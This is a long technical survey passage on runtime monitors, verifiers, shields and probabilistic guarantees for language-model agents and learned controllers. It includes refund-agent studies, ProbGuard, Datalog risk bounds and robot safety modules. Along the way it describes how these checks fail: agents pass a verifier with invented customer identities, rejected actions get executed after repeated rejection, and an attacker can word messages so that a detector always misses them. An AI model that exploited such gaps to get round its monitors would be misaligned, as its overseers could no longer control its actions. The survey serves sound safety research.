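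The verifier had little chance of stopping such calls. Its prompt required it to approve every tool that searches for a user, because an agent can't identify anyone without searching. It wasn't required to check where the name or postcode had come from. Once an invented identity had passed the search, the agent looked properly authenticated, so the verifier could approve later actions too.

Sah and colleagues propose a gate in ordinary code that rejects any identifier not found in earlier tool results. AgentLTL similarly requires every identifier in a final answer to appear in some tool output. For the refund agent, the gate would also have to accept identifiers the customer types, since no tool can return Ana's email address before the agent has looked her up. The gate would reject John Doe, a name that appeared in neither the customer's messages nor the tool results, but it wouldn't stop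 a fraudster who typed Ana's real address.

The audit may also be too strict. It counts identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state" as violations, which, taken literally, would include an order number that the customer typed. Sah and colleagues print one airline conversation as an example of successful recovery. GPT-OSS-20B tries to refund an ineligible ticket, the verifier blocks the refund, and the agent explains the policy and transfers the customer to a human. The conversation uses the design with policy rules, which had no safe completions on airline tasks in the reported results. So either this conversation came from outside the main experiment, or the audit found a violation in a run that the team considered safe.

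### Recovery after a blocked action

Sah and colleagues conclude that agents can recognise violations but can't find a permitted alternative. When the verifier with policy rules had blocked an action, GPT-OSS-20B went on to complete about 21% of airline tasks and 17% of retail tasks, and GLM-4-9B completed 24% and 6%.

These rates are low, but the models failed most tasks anyway. Over all the conversations with a verifier, the success rates were:

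| What happened in the conversation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

A rejection alone was associated with a drop of less than three percentage points, while tool errors, such as badly formatted calls, were associated with a larger drop. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that blocking an action causes an agent to fail. Any completed task also counts as a recovery in these figures, even if the agent broke a rule while completing it.

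In 28 conversations, the verifier rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason. The system then executed the last proposal anyway so the conversation could continue. Only one of these conversations succeeded. More attempts would probably not have helped, but a system that eventually executes a rejected action can't guarantee compliance.

### Why the two studies disagree

With Agent-C, Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks and 39.3% of airline tasks while obeying the rules. It is smaller than both models in the verifier study, so size alone can't explain the difference in results. Qwen3-8B may be better at using tools. Without any guard, it completed 11.3% of retail tasks while obeying the rules that Kamath and colleagues used.

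The studies also apply different rules. Agent-C's identification rule accepts a call to `find_user` with any email address, as long as the search succeeds and the user it finds owns the order. A model that guessed a real customer's address could satisfy this rule, but the audit by Sah and colleagues would count the guess as a violation. The same behaviour could therefore score 100% in one study and 0% in the other. Running that audit on Agent-C's traces would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in rules.

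The feedback also differs between Agent-C and the verifier study. Agent-C's solver applies the same test to every call, and the harness never executes a call that fails. When Qwen3-8B tried to open an order before identifying the customer, Agent-C rejected the call, and the model looked up the customer on the next turn and then completed the task. In the verifier study, a small model had to interpret the policy, explain the problem to itself and find another action. That study also used a weaker model to simulate customers, Qwen2.5-7B, whereas the Agent-C tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

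The verifier study is good evidence against relying on a small model to check itself. It provides much less evidence about a solver that checks exact rules, although the invented identifiers reveal a gap that also exists in Agent-C's published identification rule.

### Errors in the airline tasks

Flaws in τ-bench affect both studies. In 2025, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues reported that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. In many of these tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct final database is the same as the original, and an agent that never replies passes. Developers have also reported that some airline tasks have wrong reference answers, so an agent that handles the request correctly fails.

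An agent that does nothing breaks no rule about tool calls, so it would have 100% conformance and about 38% utility. On the airline tasks, utility with Agent-C was 35.8% for Qwen3-32B and 42.8% for GPT-5. Every airline success rate in the verifier study was below 30%. These figures are therefore little evidence of whether the agents were helpful.

The flaw can also raise the scores of guarded agents relative to unrestricted ones. On a task where the right outcome is no change, blocking a mistaken cancellation turns a failure into a success, even if the agent never helps the customer. This may explain part of the rise in Qwen3-32B's airline utility from 17.3% to 38.7% with AgentSpec.

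The retail results are more informative, since GLM-4-9B's success rate of about 5% suggests that an agent can pass few retail tasks by doing nothing. The conformance figures don't depend on the reference answers, because they measure whether each trace follows the rules.

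## Bounding the probability of a violation

Some of the shop's rules need no probabilities. For example, checking whether a refund exceeds the payment takes only arithmetic, which the harness can get right every time. But a rule such as "never send a customer's private data to a courier" depends on a detector that decides whether a text contains private data, and detectors make mistakes. For such a rule, the shop can promise only that the probability of a violation is at most some number *p*. To calculate *p*, it needs to know how often the detector is wrong and whether its mistakes tend to occur together.

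### Estimating an error rate

Suppose the shop tests the detector on 100 messages that contain private data, and the detector catches all of them. The measured error rate is zero, but a detector that misses 1% of such messages would also pass this test more than a third of the time.

The *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which dates from 1934, is the highest error rate still compatible with the test result. If the detector fails *k* times in *N* independent trials, the bound *u* is the solution of

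$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,u^i(1-u)^{N-i} = \alpha$$

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures if the true error rate is *u*. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. With no failures in 100 trials, the equation becomes (1 − *u*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *u* is about 2.95%. A single failure would raise the bound to 4.7%. 95% confidence means that if the shop tested many detectors this way, at most 5% of the bounds would fall below their detectors' true error rates.

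Evaluations of language models more often use the central limit theorem (CLT), which approximates the average of many results by a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that these error bars have zero width when a model gets every question right, as if the result were certain. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They also prefer other methods to Clopper-Pearson, because its intervals are usually wider than necessary. For a safety guarantee, though, a bound that is too high is better than one that is too low.

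The trials also have to be independent. If the 100 messages came from only ten customers, and the detector works well on those ten people's writing, the test provides much less information than 100 independent messages would.

### Risk over many calls

Now suppose the agent relies on the detector 20 times, and each call has a 3% risk of a miss. The chance of at least one miss depends on how the errors are related:

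| Relation between the errors | Risk over 20 calls |
|---|---|
| They always occur together | 3% |
| They are independent | 45% |
| Unknown | up to 59% |

The 45% is 1 − (1 − *u*)²⁰. The 59% is 20*u*, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. The risk reaches this maximum if two errors never occur in the same run.

To keep the risk over 20 calls to at most 1% without assuming anything about dependence between calls, the shop needs an error rate of at most 0.05% per call. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 trials with no failures.

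### Rules with uncertain facts

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to whole runs. Its monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability that the next action breaks the policy, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

The usual alternative is to turn each probability into a yes or no. In one example, an agent wants to send text based on two earlier messages to an outside service. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message contains a company's confidential information, and 0.25 for the second. With a threshold of 0.50, a conventional monitor treats both messages as harmless and allows the call. But the probability that at least one is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59 if the two are independent. Otherwise it could be as high as 0.70,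 or as low as 0.45 if the second message is confidential only when the first one is. A monitor that uses the upper bound of 0.70 blocks the call however the two are related.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues write policies in Datalog, a logic language made up of facts and if-then rules. In their main example, adapted here to the shop, the agent runs a redaction tool on Ana's complaint to remove private data, joins the result to a delivery note, and sends the combined report to a courier:

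```
0.9 :: private(complaint).
0.2 :: private(note).
0.1 :: redaction_fails.

private(redacted) :- private(complaint), redaction_fails.
private(report)   :- private(redacted).
private(report)   :- private(note).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". The first three lines are the *base facts*, whose probabilities come from detectors and tests of the redaction tool. The rules describe what each of the agent's actions does to private data.

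Three base facts can be true or false in eight combinations. Nobody knows the probability of each combination, but those probabilities can't be negative, they must total 1, and they must agree with the three given numbers. For example, the four combinations in which the complaint is private must total 0.9. Subject to these constraints, a solver finds the probabilities that make a leak most likely. This is a *linear program*, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Here is its solution next to the probabilities under independence:

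| Complaint private | Redaction fails | Note private | Report private | If independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.018 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 0.072 | 0.1 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 0.162 | 0.2 |
| yes | no | no | no | 0.648 | 0.6 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 0.002 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | no | 0.008 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 0.018 | 0 |
| no | no | no | no | 0.072 | 0.1 |

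The risk of a leak is 0.272 if the facts are independent and 0.3 in the worst case. It can't be higher because a leak requires either a failed redaction or a private note, and their probabilities total 0.3. If the shop blocks anything with a risk of 0.3 or more, it will release this report if it assumes independence.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose the agent runs the redaction tool twice on the same complaint. If the failures were independent, the chance that both attempts fail would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But a tool that misses a phone number the first time will probably miss it again, so the actual chance may be close to 10%.

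### A faster calculation that is still safe

The number of combinations doubles with every base fact, so 30 facts give more than a billion. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore replace the linear program with a smaller problem that keeps only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. For 30 facts, that is 465 numbers. These are enough to express the rules because any rule can be split into steps with at most two inputs. For example, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B minus the probability of both.

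The numbers must also be consistent with one another. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if fact *i* is true and 0 if it is false. For any weights *w*, the average of

$$(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)^2$$

can't be negative, because a square never is. Multiplying out the square leaves only single facts and pairs, so this condition uses only numbers that the smaller problem contains. Problems with a condition of this form are called *semidefinite programs*, and solvers can handle them without listing all the combinations.

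Some numbers pass this test even though no real distribution could produce them. For example, the test accepts the probabilities for three fair coins of which any two agree only a quarter of the time. No such coins can exist, because in any toss of three coins at least two agree. The solver therefore searches through every real distribution and some impossible ones, so the maximum it finds is at least as high as the true maximum. If this maximum is below the shop's limit, the true risk is too. Because it can be higher than the true risk, the monitor may block some actions unnecessarily.

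Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the benchmark Intercode-NL2Bash and 377 agent runs from ATBench. They compared it with simulation that assumes independence, with yes-or-no thresholds, and with Praline, a slower system from *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025) that also allows for dependence. The table gives percentages for a risk limit of 0.5.

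| Method | Shell: violations blocked | Shell: blocks that were justified | Agent runs: violations blocked | Agent runs: blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 70.2 | 100 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Simulation | 70.2 | 100 | 91.9 | 100 |
| Praline | 100 | 97.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Semidefinite program | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A "violation" in this test is an action whose worst-case risk, according to the exact linear program, exceeds the limit. Any sound upper bound must catch all of these, so blocking 100% of them was expected. The team also generated the detectors' error rates at random and left out tasks too large for the exact calculation. The results therefore show that the approximation is close, but not how many real leaks it would prevent. Across all three limits, at least 98% of the approximation's blocks were justified. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, compared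 with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline. On a third benchmark, about leaks in cryptographic software, neither system made an error, but Praline was faster.

Developers can also specify known dependence in the monitor, which may lower the bound. If private files tend to occur together, the chance that at least one file in a report is private is lower than if they occurred independently. In a version of the shell tasks with such files and a risk limit of 0.2, 61% of the blocks based on simulation were justified, compared with 98% of those based on the semidefinite program.

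### Attackers and long runs

All of these bounds assume that an attacker can't influence the error rates of the detectors and tools. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that this could hold if the detectors read only trusted input or resist manipulation, but they don't test it. The shop's detector reads customers' messages, so a fraudster could find a wording that it always misses. The error rate for that wording would be 100%, but the monitor would still use 3% in its calculations. The method is therefore better suited to accidental leaks than to prompt injection, even though the paper includes injection in the threat.

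The bound grows with the number of calls. If each call carries a 3% risk and nothing is known about the dependence between calls, the bound reaches 100% after 34 calls, and the monitor would have to block everything. Someone must also specify how each tool treats private data, which is easy for a command that copies a file but hard for a script that the agent has just written.

### Markov chains and PCTL

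The model's choices are another source of uncertainty. *Probabilistic model checking* uses the probability of each action, whereas an ordinary model checker has to treat every action as possible.

Its simplest model is the *Markov chain*, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Advances and Challenges of Probabilistic Model Checking*, define as a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. The probabilities out of each state total 1. Suppose the refund agent behaves like this chain:

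| From | Not identified | Identified | Violation | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not identified | 8% | 90% | 2% | 0% |
| Identified | 4% | 0% | 1% | 95% |

The 4% covers customers who move on to a different order, whose owner the agent must then identify. "Violation" and "Finished" end the run.

Let *x* be the probability of ever reaching a violation from "Not identified", and *y* the same probability from "Identified". Each is the average over the possible next steps:

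$$
\begin{aligned}
x &= 0.02 + 0.08x + 0.90y\\
y &= 0.01 + 0.04x
\end{aligned}
$$

Solving the equations gives *x* = 3.3% and *y* = 1.1%. Larger chains have one equation per state, and computers solve them the same way.

*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) turns such numbers into rules. It uses the operators of temporal logic inside an operator P, which sets a limit on their probability. The formula

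$$P_{\le 0.05}\,[\Diamond\,\text{violation}]$$

means that the probability of ever reaching a violation is at most 5%. It is true at the start of this chain, but would be false with a limit of 1%. As PRISM's *The P operator* explains, developers can also ask the model checker for the probability itself, or limit the number of steps. Within two steps, the probability of a violation is 3.1%. PRISM accepts LTL formulas inside P too. The shop could require the identification rule, ¬refund W identified, to hold with a probability of at least 99%. Even the payment rule, which no monitor can ever confirm from a finite trace, has an exact probability in a given chain.

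Some choices, such as what a customer will write next, have no known probabilities. A *Markov decision process* leaves those choices open, and the model checker calculates the highest risk over all ways of making them. Suppose a pushy customer can raise the risk of a violation in the "Not identified" state from 2% to 10% per step and lower the chance of identification from 90% to 82%. The highest risk over the whole conversation is then 12%.

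### Learning the chain from traces

For a language-model agent, these probabilities have to come from observed behaviour. *Pro2Guard* (2025) presents a system, since renamed ProbGuard, that learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses it to predict violations. It is the only system for probabilistic safety among the studies Dantas and colleagues reviewed. They also mention AgentGuard, which is not one of those studies and learns a Markov decision process while the agent is running.

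One of ProbGuard's rules for household robots is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The system works in four steps:

1. A domain expert chooses yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state.
2. ProbGuard counts the transitions in the traces. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 steps and turned it on at 31 of them, which gives a probability of 16.8%.
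3. It can add 1 to the count of every transition that is physically possible, so that an event missing from the traces doesn't get a probability of zero. If the agent took 30 steps from a state with three possible successors and never reached one of them, that successor gets 1/33, or 3%.
4. During a run, it looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this is below a threshold θ, it stops the agent or adds a warning to the prompt.

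TRAC's predictive monitor instead samples a few continuations and looks at most three steps ahead. A chain covers any number of steps. ProbGuard can also calculate the answers in advance, so each check took less than 50 milliseconds in the household tests.

Those tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The figures are percentages of runs.

| Response to high risk | θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
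|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |

The strictest setting reduced unsafe runs by 94% but reduced completed tasks by 82%. Stopping runs at random would reduce both by the same proportion, so the predictions helped only moderately here. Warnings gave a much better tradeoff, reducing unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by 20%. However, the agent can ignore a warning, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

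The team also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 39 seconds ahead. The longest warning times came with θ = 0.7, but at that setting it also raised an alarm in every safe run. With θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, and warning times ranged from 16 seconds down to a hundredth of a second. Since one check took about a tenth of a second, the shortest warning would have come too late.

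### What the prediction assumes

*ProbGuard* includes a theorem that, with enough traces, the calculated probability is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The experiments used 30 per task, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the chains behind the published results. Even with enough traces, an ε of 0.1 is coarse, because the true risk could be 15% when the calculated risk is 5%.

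The theorem also assumes that the system is a Markov chain, meaning that the next step depends only on the current state. But a language model's output can depend on the whole conversation. Suppose the refund agent never pays an unidentified customer who asks once, but does so 4% of the time after the customer has insisted. If half of the recorded steps come from each kind of conversation, the chain gives 2% for both, which is too high for the customer who asks once and too low for the one who insists. The shop could add whether the customer has insisted to the state, but each new fact can double the number of states, so the shop would need more traces to estimate the transitions.

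Finally, the agent's future runs have to resemble the runs in the traces. The developers collect the traces before deployment and don't update the chain afterwards, so a new model, a changed prompt or a new kind of fraud can make its probabilities wrong, and nothing in the calculation will show the error. ProbGuard's warnings also change the agent's behaviour. The chain describes an agent that never received them, so it can't give the probability that the agent will stay safe after a warning.

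## Temporal guarantees for trained control policies

ProbGuard has to estimate how an agent and its surroundings behave from recorded runs, but for a robot or a simulated vehicle, engineers often have equations of motion, or at least a table of where each action can lead. With such a *model of the dynamics*, they can prove facts about the future that no monitor of a refund agent could establish. The agent is usually a *control policy*, a neural network that reads the state and outputs a movement or motor command. Most of these policies are trained by reinforcement learning, often in simulation.

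### Shielding

A monitor can safely refuse a refund because refusing leaves the total unchanged. But a car at high speed keeps moving even if the monitor refuses an action, so the monitor has to act while the car can still be kept safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced *shielding* for temporal-logic rules. This method works out in advance the states from which the system can still be kept safe.

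Suppose the shop has a delivery robot in a corridor. The charger is in cell 0, and cells 1, 2 and 3 lie to its right. Each move to a neighbouring cell uses one unit of battery. Reaching the charger refills the battery to four units, and the robot may wait there. The rule is that the battery must never be empty away from the charger. The shield's safe states come from a backward calculation:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule, which means battery 0 in cells 1, 2 and 3.
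2. Mark every state from which all moves lead to marked states. With battery 1, the robot can get from cell 1 to the charger, but from cell 2 or 3 every move empties the battery in the corridor.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. With battery 2 in cell 3, the only move leads to cell 2 with battery 1, which is now marked. After that, there is nothing left to mark.

| Battery | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
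|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | safe | safe | marked in round 2 |
| 1 | safe | marked in round 1 | marked in round 1 |
| 0 | breaks the rule | breaks the rule | breaks the rule |

In the safe states, the battery level is at least the cell number. Every safe state has a move to another safe state, so the shield can keep this condition true forever.

The robot leaves the charger with four units and arrives in cell 2 with two. If the policy chose "right", the robot would reach cell 3 with one unit. A monitor that checks only the next state would allow the move because the battery wouldn't be empty yet, but the robot would stop one move later. The shield replaces "right" with "left". Dantas and colleagues point out that run-time monitors for language-model agents, such as AgentSpec and Agent-C, guarantee safety for only one step or a short horizon.

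The shielded robot never visits cell 3, because the round trip takes six units. A parcel for cell 3 therefore stays undelivered, even though the robot always obeys the rule.

The calculation doesn't use the neural network, so the shield works for any policy, including one that is still learning. In most of the 2017 experiments, shielding also improved learning. The paper acknowledges that someone has to supply a model of which actions are unsafe in which states, and argues that this is unavoidable.

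### Shields that accept some risk

If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, no trip is completely safe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore calculate the *risk* of each action, which is the probability of ever breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\cdot r_{\min}(s')$$

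Here *r*_min(*s*′) is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from state *s*′. The shield allows an action if its risk is below a chosen limit.

Suppose each move has a 10% chance of failing. A failed move uses a unit of battery but leaves the robot where it is. In cell 1 with battery 3, "left" strands the robot only if three attempts in a row fail, so its risk is 0.1%. If "right" succeeds, the robot is in cell 2 with two units left and gets home only if its next two moves both succeed, a risk of 19%. If "right" fails, the robot has two attempts to get home from cell 1, a risk of 1%. The risk of "right" is 0.9 × 19% + 0.1 × 1% = 17.2%. With a limit of 5%, the shield allows only "left".

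The limit applies to each decision rather than to the robot's whole working life. Each visit to cell 1 has a risk of 0.1%, so over 1,000 visits the robot has a 63% chance of getting stranded. If every action exceeds the limit, Pranger and Könighofer's shield allows the least risky one.

They can also replace the probabilities with an opponent who always chooses the worst outcome. The guarantee then doesn't depend on the 10% estimate. However, an opponent who could make every move fail would strand the robot in cell 1, so the shield would never let it leave the charger.

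### Verifying a network together with its surroundings

A shield overrules the policy when necessary. The alternative is to prove that the policy never needs overruling. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the combined system as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \bigl(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon\bigr)\,\delta$$

where *x* is the state, *F* the physics, *u*(*x*) the network's command, *B* its effect on each part of the state, ε a disturbance within known limits, and δ the length of a time step. The system is safe if every run reaches the goal and none enters an unsafe region. There are infinitely many possible starting states and disturbances, so the verifier calculates with whole sets of states at once, a method called *reachability analysis*.

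The exact sets have complicated shapes. Most tools use simpler, larger sets, and the excess can grow at every step. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give a small example of a network with memory. At each step it receives two inputs between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),\quad z_t = \text{ReLU}(y_1 - y_2 + z_{t-1})$$

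where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and *z* starts at 0. Is *z* at most 2 after three steps? *Bound propagation* keeps only a range for each quantity. It finds that *y*₁ is between 0 and 1 and *y*₂ between 0 and 2, so *y*₁ − *y*₂ might be as high as 1. The upper bound on *z* therefore rises by 1 per step and reaches 3, and the method can't answer the question. In fact *z* is always 0, because *y*₁ is never larger than *y*₂. The ranges lose the information that both come from the same inputs.

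An exact method keeps this information by introducing a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU, but the number of combinations can double with each variable. Hosseini and colleagues try bound propagation first. If that fails, they use its ranges to fix the values of some variables, then solve for the rest exactly.

They can also check LTL rules with no time limit. To prove that a property always holds, they look for an invariant, for example by collecting reachable states until no new ones appear. To refute a claim that the system eventually reaches a goal, they search for a loop that never reaches it, as an ordinary model checker does, except that each state includes the network's memory. They prove that no algorithm can decide every such rule, so their method sometimes returns "unknown".

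### How far network verification scales

Hosseini and colleagues tested networks with one or two recurrent layers (layers with memory) of 8 to 32 units each. One rule required the network to balance a pole on a cart forever. For a network with two layers of 16 units, they proved this rule in 5 to 12 seconds at each of four limits on the pole's angle. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks exceeded the 10,000-second time limit. The formula for this rule, which may be misprinted, limits the pole's lean in only one direction, so it would allow the pole to fall the other way.

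Another task was to check whether a simulated moon lander tilts by less than 6 degrees after a given number of steps. The network had two layers of 32 units. The table gives running times in seconds for the older tool RNSVerify, the exact method alone, and the exact method combined with bound propagation.

| Steps ahead | RNSVerify | Exact method alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | less than 0.1 |
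| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The combination is a clear improvement, but a landing takes far more than ten steps. With several agents, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

The simulators' equations contain sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues replace with straight-line pieces. A proof about those pieces applies to the original equations only if it allows for the approximation error. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this problem by enclosing the true equations between upper and lower bounds, but they still call scalability the central obstacle in the field. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis from the starting states with backward analysis to try to reduce the computation needed.

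*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit of reachability analysis at hundreds of neurons, whereas the motion planners it studies have millions. It therefore uses a small, verified controller to follow the path that the large planner proposes, and proves that the resulting motion is safe.

Another approach uses a *barrier function* to avoid calculating sets over many steps. The function is negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and no step can take it from negative to positive, so "the function is negative" is an invariant. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that barrier functions and similar certificates scale better but can express only simple rules, such as staying in a region or settling at a point. The function is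 often represented by a second neural network, which a verifier must then check. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to train the controller and its certificate together, using the states where the check fails to guide further training.

### Checking a language model state by state

Language models have billions of weights, far too many for this kind of analysis. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, instead ask the model what it would do in every state it can reach. One of their tasks is Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. The state space grows as follows:

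1. The tool describes the starting state in a prompt and asks the model for a move.
2. It looks up where that move can lead. On the ice, the agent moves as intended a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other. If the model answers "down" in the top-left corner, the agent may end up in the cell below, in the cell to the right, or still in the corner because of the wall.
3. The tool adds these states and asks the model about each new one, until no new states appear.
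4. Every state now has one chosen action with known probabilities, so the result is a Markov chain. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the probability of failure.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that model checking covers the whole chain, whereas simulation only estimates the probability from sampled runs. The table gives some of the results.

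| Task and failure | Model | States | Seconds | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, falling in | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 17 | 15,276 | 98% |
| Frozen Lake, falling in | Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 13 | 97% |
| Frozen Lake, falling in | Mistral 7B | 4 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Taxi, running out of fuel | Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 13 | 100% |
| Taxi, running out of fuel | Gemma 3 4B | 11 | 21 | 0% |
| Stock trading, going bankrupt | Llama 3.2 3B | 691 | 678 | 15% |

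A small policy trained by reinforcement learning had an 18% probability of falling into the water. The language models were small and ran on a single PC, so these scores are weak evidence about the abilities of current models. Waiting for answers took nearly all the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, needed more than four hours for 17 states.

Mistral's perfect score is misleading. The frisbee is six moves from the start, so a run that reaches it passes through at least seven states, but Mistral's chain has only four. The numbers fit a policy that always answers "up" and slides along the top row forever without falling in or reaching the frisbee.

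Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed, so the same prompt always produced the same answer, and gave the model no memory of earlier steps. A deployed agent usually has neither restriction. The refund agent's prompt contains the whole conversation, and customers can type anything, so the number of possible states is unlimited.

### Rewards based on a formula

Developers can also use a temporal formula during training. Manganaris and colleagues describe the usual method, which translates the formula into an automaton and adds the automaton's state to the policy's input. For "visit A, then B", the policy needs this state because it records whether the policy has visited A. The policy earns a reward when the automaton makes progress. However, some early reward schemes could give the highest reward to a policy that wasn't the most likely to satisfy the formula.

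In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) penalize policies for violating linear temporal logic (LTL) constraints. This reduced violations in a driving simulator and other tests, but did not rule them out.

A reward gives no guarantee because training maximises an average. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point per delivery and loses 10 if it gets stranded. A route that strands it 2% of the time earns 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78 points per trip on average, while waiting at the charger earns nothing, so training favours the risky route. A larger penalty would help, but the policy would still learn only from situations that occur in training. AgentLTL's reward for tool-using agents has the same limitation.

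Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that learning from LTL objectives is intractable in general. Whether an "always" property holds can depend on an arbitrarily rare event, so no fixed number of training runs is enough for every environment.

### Training a policy that passes verification

Wang and Zhu, in *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, make the proof part of training. In one example, an agent must visit four rooms in a circle forever without touching certain walls. Their system, VEL-∞, works like this:

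1. It divides the circle into four legs. The precondition of each leg is a region near the centre of one room, and the postcondition is a region near the centre of the next.
2. It trains a neural network on each leg with ordinary rewards.
3. It fits a simpler policy to the network. At each time step, this policy's command is a weighted sum of the state's coordinates plus a constant. The weights must imitate the network as closely as possible while passing the verifier.
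4. The verifier calculates every state the agent can reach during the leg and checks that none touches a wall and that the last ones satisfy the postcondition. Those last states become the precondition of the next leg.
5. It checks that the circle ends inside the region where it began, so the agent can repeat it forever.

VEL-∞ produced verified policies that are simpler than the original networks. It did so for all eight tasks tested, including flying a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor between three points. In one example, the network trained only on rewards hit a wall, while the simpler policy passed. The proof combines Hoare's sequence rule with an invariant, and it proves a liveness property because each leg ends after a fixed number of steps. It requires known equations of motion and limits on disturbances, and it covers only the simpler policies, not the original networks.

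*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses a failed proof to identify which local changes a controller needs. The method applies to controllers that can be represented exactly as logic circuits, so that a repair can be an exact patch.

### A safety module for language-model robots

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) applied LTL to robots whose actions GPT-4 chose. A language model translated rules such as "don't pick up the pie before putting the salmon in the fridge" into LTL formulas, which an expert checked. A safety module then used an automaton to test each proposed action. If an action broke a rule, the module blocked it, and GPT-4 received an explanation and proposed another. The module also prevented the robot from ending a task before it had fulfilled rules such as "visit the television afterwards".

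The table gives the percentages of simulated household tasks that the robot completed and in which it broke no rule.

| Setup | Completed | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 94 | 30 |
| Rules in the prompt | 100 | 56 |
| Safety module, unchecked formulas | 88 | 94 |
| Safety module, checked formulas | 98 | 100 |

On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules per task, the module again prevented every violation, while putting the rules in the prompt prevented violations in only 34% of runs. But the tests assumed no mechanical failures, and in simulation the module read the truth of each proposition directly from the simulator. As with Agent-C, the 100% success rate applies only to the formulas that the module enforced.

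The module checks whether the formula can still come true, but unlike a shield, it does not check whether the robot can still make it true. In the corridor, it would let the robot enter cell 3 with one unit of battery, because the robot has not yet broken the rule about empty batteries.

Later systems address this in part. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes methods that calculate which states a proposed action could put a robot or car in, and allow the action only if all of them are safe. Other systems check commands or plans before the robot moves. RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%, according to *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026). The system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi and Vishnunandan, 2026) first rejects unsafe or defective commands, then assigns invariants, conditions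 for acting and conditions for aborting to each accepted task. The solver Z3 checks these.

### Errors in the model of the dynamics

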